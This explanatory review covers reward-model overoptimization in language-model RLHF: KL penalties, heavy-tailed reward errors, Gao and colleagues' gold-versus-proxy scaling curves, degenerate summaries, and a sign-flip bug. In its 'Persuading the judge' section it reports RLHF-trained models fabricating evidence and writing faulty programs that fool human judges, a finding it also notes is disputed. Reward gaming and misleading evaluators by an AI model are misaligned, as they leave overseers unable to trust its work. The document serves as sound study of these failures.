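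A pretrained language model already has most of the skill that the task needs, so the labels don't have to teach it grammar or how to stay on topic. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to shift a model's style, and people preferred the new model's text to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was positive feeling and 86% when it was vivid description.

Fluency is also easy to lose and hard to regain. In one of their runs, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the policy was trained to produce text that the reward model rated as low as possible while still staying close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The text was still fluent because the penalty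 had preserved the language even as the reward pushed quality down.

### Errors that cost almost nothing

A KL penalty works only if large errors in the learned reward are so rare under the reference model that a policy must move far from it to produce them often. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out what happens when they are not. The crucial property is the tail of the error, or how quickly errors become rarer as they grow larger in text from the reference model.

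Suppose the error on the reference model's replies exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, which is a light tail. A policy could gain an average of 1,000 points from errors by writing a reply with an error of a million once in every thousand replies. The reference model writes such a reply with probability e^(−1,000,000), so the KL divergence is about 1,000. If β = 1, the penalty is about as large as the gain.

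Now suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², a heavy tail. The reference writes a reply with an error above a million once in 10¹² attempts. A policy that raises that rate to once in a thousand gains about 1,000 points of average learned reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. It behaves exactly like the reference in the other 999 of 1,000 replies, so its true quality hardly changes. Making β a hundred times larger wouldn't prevent this.

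Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward without being any more useful than the reference. With light-tailed errors, the best policies become arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens. They searched for texts with extreme scores under existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. This supports using the penalty, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails, as many real-world quantities do.

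The light-tailed theorem is hard to reconcile with Stiennon and colleagues' finding that summaries got worse when the penalty became too weak. The theorem describes the best policy under each penalty, but a trained policy may be far from it. Light-tailed errors can also do harm at the distances policies move from the pretrained model in practice. Copying whole sentences, for example, required no extreme score.

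Laidlaw and colleagues object to the penalty on different grounds. They argue that it should compare the states that a policy's actions lead to, rather than the probabilities of the actions. In all their test environments, limiting the states that the policy visits gave higher true reward than limiting its action probabilities. In some environments, they had trouble finding a strength for the action penalty that both prevented exploitation and left room for real improvement.

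The action penalty suits text well because the state is the text so far, and only the model's own words change it during a reply. The penalty summed over all the tokens is therefore a penalty on the finished reply. In a control task the sum also limits where the policy can go, but an episode may last thousands of steps. A total of 10 nats allows about 0.4 per token in a 24-token continuation but only 0.001 per step in a 10,000-step episode. A designer who allows more per step lets small differences accumulate, as they did with the insulin doses. A language model that runs commands on a computer over many steps is closer to the control case, because the computer's state changes along with the text.

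## What did the early results foretell about language models, and what differed?

The 2017 and 2018 papers tested only games and simulated robots. Whether their results foretold anything about language models depends on whether later researchers found the same pattern in text, and for the same reasons. Two OpenAI studies allow a comparison, because both optimised text increasingly strongly against a frozen reward model and measured how its quality changed.

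### Summaries pushed too far

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with different KL coefficients against an earlier version of their summarisation reward model, which had 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. The policy ended 3.8 nats from its supervised starting model with a coefficient of 0.10, 9.4 nats away with 0.07, and 19 nats away with 0.05, so halving the coefficient moved it five times as far. The most heavily optimised policy whose summaries they published had moved 250 nats.

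Labelers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' authors. Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preference for them fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the two were anti-correlated, so people tended to like a policy less when the model rated it higher.

One post came from a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics. The 250-nat policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Most of the published examples have somebody "stubbornly" doing something despite a reasonable compromise, followed by three question marks, a misspelt phrase about negative effects and a plea for help. The researchers note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the post.

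### A reward model in people's place

Measuring a whole curve this way takes a great many human judgments. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They took a reward model with 6 billion weights from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train models that follow instructions, and defined its score as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons and held out the rest.

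They optimised each proxy separately with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n replies to a prompt and the reply with the highest proxy score is kept. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but its output still has a KL divergence from the starting policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

The gold score first rose and then fell under both methods. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's score set to zero, these formulas fitted the curves:

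$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gain wears off. Gao and colleagues fitted both separately for each method. Take two examples with invented values. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n gains at most 1.25 points, at 6.25 nats, and the gain falls back to zero at 25 nats. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, reinforcement learning gains at most 1.36 points, at 7.4 nats, and the gain falls back to zero at 55 nats. Past its zero point, each method's policy is worse than the one it started from. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted scores up to n = 60,000.

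Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined later. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which the proxies did barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a large gain, but making four passes over the same 2,000 gave none.

Gao and colleagues explain the shape with two kinds of error. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, selecting high scores also selects some noise. When the noise varies as much as the quality, only half of each extra proxy point reflects true quality. This kind of error slows the gold score's rise but can't make it fall. They attribute the fall mostly to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after more of it stops helping.

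Their best-of-n example, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how uneven this can be for a single prompt.

| Replies to choose from | Answer the proxy picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rambling text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
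| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so the stand-in for people makes mistakes too.

### What the penalty contributed

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of various strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably raise the gold score. It also made the policy stop moving sooner, and they compare its effect to stopping training early.

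They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy, which slows its drift from the starting policy. That indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they don't know why. The experiment gives reason to doubt that the penalty makes exploitation less likely at a given distance from the starting policy, but it doesn't show that moving far from that policy is harmless. Developers have kept the penalty, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as typical.

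### How much more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves change with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for one with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion weights, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192.

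The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, while growth in proportion to the number of comparisons explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm did almost as well (99.0%), so the exact form is less certain than the slowness. Their theory gives a ceiling for the gain over the starting policy:

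$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is large and p is 1, increasing M from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling by only 38%.

The theory assumes that researchers choose which replies to compare without knowing anything about the replies' true reward. Online updating breaks this assumption because the policy that writes the new replies has already learned from earlier labels. The experiments also involved no policy training and no human labels. The slow growth therefore applies to labels collected in advance, the condition under which the early agents failed.

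### Which findings reappeared

The clearest match between the early results and language models is that learned and true reward diverged. Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both found this in text, as Ibarz and colleagues had with frozen reward models in three Atari games. Neither group cites Ibarz and colleagues for it. Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2019 robotics paper for similar behaviour. Gao and colleagues cite general collections of examples, including the DeepMind post that presented the specification gaming list, and say that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy model produces very similar curves. The Atari result was not necessarily forgotten, since Dario Amodei is an author of the 2017 and 2018 papers and of the summarisation paper.

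The gold model serves the same purpose as the synthetic oracle in Atari, and it too always prefers the higher-scoring item. But a game's score defines success, whereas the gold model is itself a network fitted to human comparisons. Gao and colleagues give the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real people. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, the measured decline understates the real one.

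Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, sampled from the gold model under the Bradley–Terry rule. This changed a third of the labels, but the trend held with a slightly looser fit. Bradley–Terry noise falls mainly on close pairs, whereas the reversed answers that hurt the performance of simulated robots so much affected obvious pairs as often as close ones.

Evidence in text that fresh labels help comes mainly from Anthropic's weekly rounds, and Gao and colleagues credit that project, not the Atari work, for the advice to keep updating. They also worked out what their formula implies if a developer splits the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model:

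$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, one round gives a gold score of 1.2, two rounds give 2.6, and four give 4.0. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. They did not test this result, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. It must fail once the rounds become very short. The noise that slows the initial rise would remain with any number of rounds.

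Stiennon and colleagues did collect labels on their optimised policies. Of about 17,600 new comparisons for their final reward model, roughly 12,000 included a summary from a policy trained on the earlier reward model. Those policies had moved 3.8 to 19 nats, so the labels did not cover the 250-nat summaries. The researchers also changed the training settings and cleaned the data, so the improvement can't be credited to these labels alone.

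### Does test accuracy warn of trouble?

The Atari results and Tien and colleagues' later experiment with the Reacher arm gave little reason to trust a reward model just because it fit its labels well. Results from text are more favourable. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and number of labels, and they found weak evidence for this.

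Their proxies all learned from the same kind of replies, so held-out loss could rank them sensibly. It could not show where a proxy's gold score would peak, because even good proxies eventually failed. Tien and colleagues also had perfect labels and test data like the training data, so the difference in results may come from the irrelevant inputs to the arm's reward model.

The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers on 69.7% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised model, but on 62.3% of those between summaries from the trained policy. Agreement between labelers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so much of the reward model's drop may be because the trained policy's summaries were harder to tell apart.

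### Persuading the judge

Gao and colleagues cite only one early case of exploitation, the simulated hand that seemed to grasp an object but didn't. They use it to illustrate a limit of their own setup, which can't show that labelers may choose what merely appears to match their intent, because a gold model defines the truth.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested directly whether models learn to mislead human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference-based reinforcement learning in language-model work. In one task, a model with 7 billion weights read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem. Forty-five people judged outputs from before and after RLHF. They had three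 minutes per answer and ten per program, and could run their own tests on the programs.

| Training reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

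Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote. Judges spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as on the original models', so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Policies trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

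In the grasping case, the labelers who were fooled by the hand supplied the training labels, whereas Wen and colleagues' judges evaluated outputs only after training. The programming experiment used a handwritten reward, a fixed pair of tests, rather than a reward model fitted to comparisons. Wen and colleagues cite the 2017 paper for the method but don't mention the hand in their main text.

The evidence is also in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they think made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. They call their own empirical evidence partial in the paper, and in a LessWrong post they say they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates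 incentives to mislead. These language-model experiments therefore still provide no undisputed counterpart to the grasping hand, though the reasoning behind that example also applies to text.

| Early finding | Counterpart in language models | Do the later researchers cite the early papers for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward rises while true reward falls | Strong: Stiennon and colleagues, Gao and colleagues | No |
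| A scoring program can replace people in tests | Strong, but the program is itself a learned model | No |
| Labels on the current policy's behaviour help | Moderate: weekly rounds helped, and the formula for repeated rounds is untested | No, Gao and colleagues credit Anthropic's work |
| Good fit to the labels is weak protection | Mixed: held-out loss did help to rank proxies | No |
| Judges can be fooled | Disputed: Wen and colleagues | Gao and colleagues do, Wen and colleagues don't |

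### A policy that starts out competent

Unlike the 2017 agents, the policies in both OpenAI studies had been pretrained and then trained on human-written examples. They could already write some good replies, so best-of-n sampling improved the gold score without further training, by using the reward model to select those replies. An untrained Pong player, by contrast, would almost certainly lose even the best of a thousand games.

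This probably explains why labels collected only at the start worked so much better in text. Gao and colleagues' proxies, like the reward model in the 2017 Pong experiment, had no labels on later policies. But the Pong labels came from play that hardly ever won a point, while the text labels came from replies that varied enough in quality to show the difference between good and bad. The text policy could therefore improve considerably before its replies became unlike the labeled ones.

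A better starting policy did not prevent exploitation, however. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion weights, so the evidence is limited. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical.

### One score per reply

In the language studies, the reward model scores a finished reply once. An Atari agent receives a learned reward at every step, so it could keep collecting reward by looping on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. A summary that ends in "pls halp" receives its misplaced reward once, and the policy can repeat the trick only in its next reply. Scoring only finished replies also prevents rewards from coming too early within a reply.

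This should limit the damage from a small error, but neither OpenAI study varied the number of linked steps to isolate the effect. Aouad and colleagues expect exploitation to get worse with long-running agents, but they didn't test this because their experiments used single replies.

### Decline and collapse

The three Atari failures were sharp drops, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold scores bend downwards smoothly. They plot those scores against the square root of KL divergence, but this choice of axis doesn't explain the difference. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

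Averaging probably explains part of the difference. Each point on their curves is an average over many prompts, and a policy can go wrong on some prompts while improving on others. For a single prompt, such as the riddle, the gold score jumps up and down. Each Atari plot shows one run of one game, where a single new habit can account for nearly all of the play. Six of the nine games had no large drop, so the early results were not uniformly abrupt either.

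The final behaviours look more alike than the processes that led to them. At 250 nats, the summarisation policy had settled on one template for almost any post, much as the agent in Montezuma's Revenge had settled on one rung of the ladder. The policy's text was still related to the task, while the agent scored nothing.

### Distance as a measure

Gao and colleagues found that, for language models, reward curves were regular enough to predict when plotted against KL divergence from the starting policy. The Atari papers showed that exploitation happened in some games and not in others, but gave no formula for when it would begin.

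KL divergence isn't a comparable scale across optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that, at the same average learned reward, labelers judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, although the reinforcement learning policy had moved further in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues add that a well-aimed change could alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

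A developer also needs to know where on the scale to stop, and in these experiments the peak could be found only by using the gold model. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests a KL budget that grows with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons, so each doubling of M justifies about 0.7 nats more. But they did not measure p, a stylised quantity for how well labels on some prompts carry over to others.
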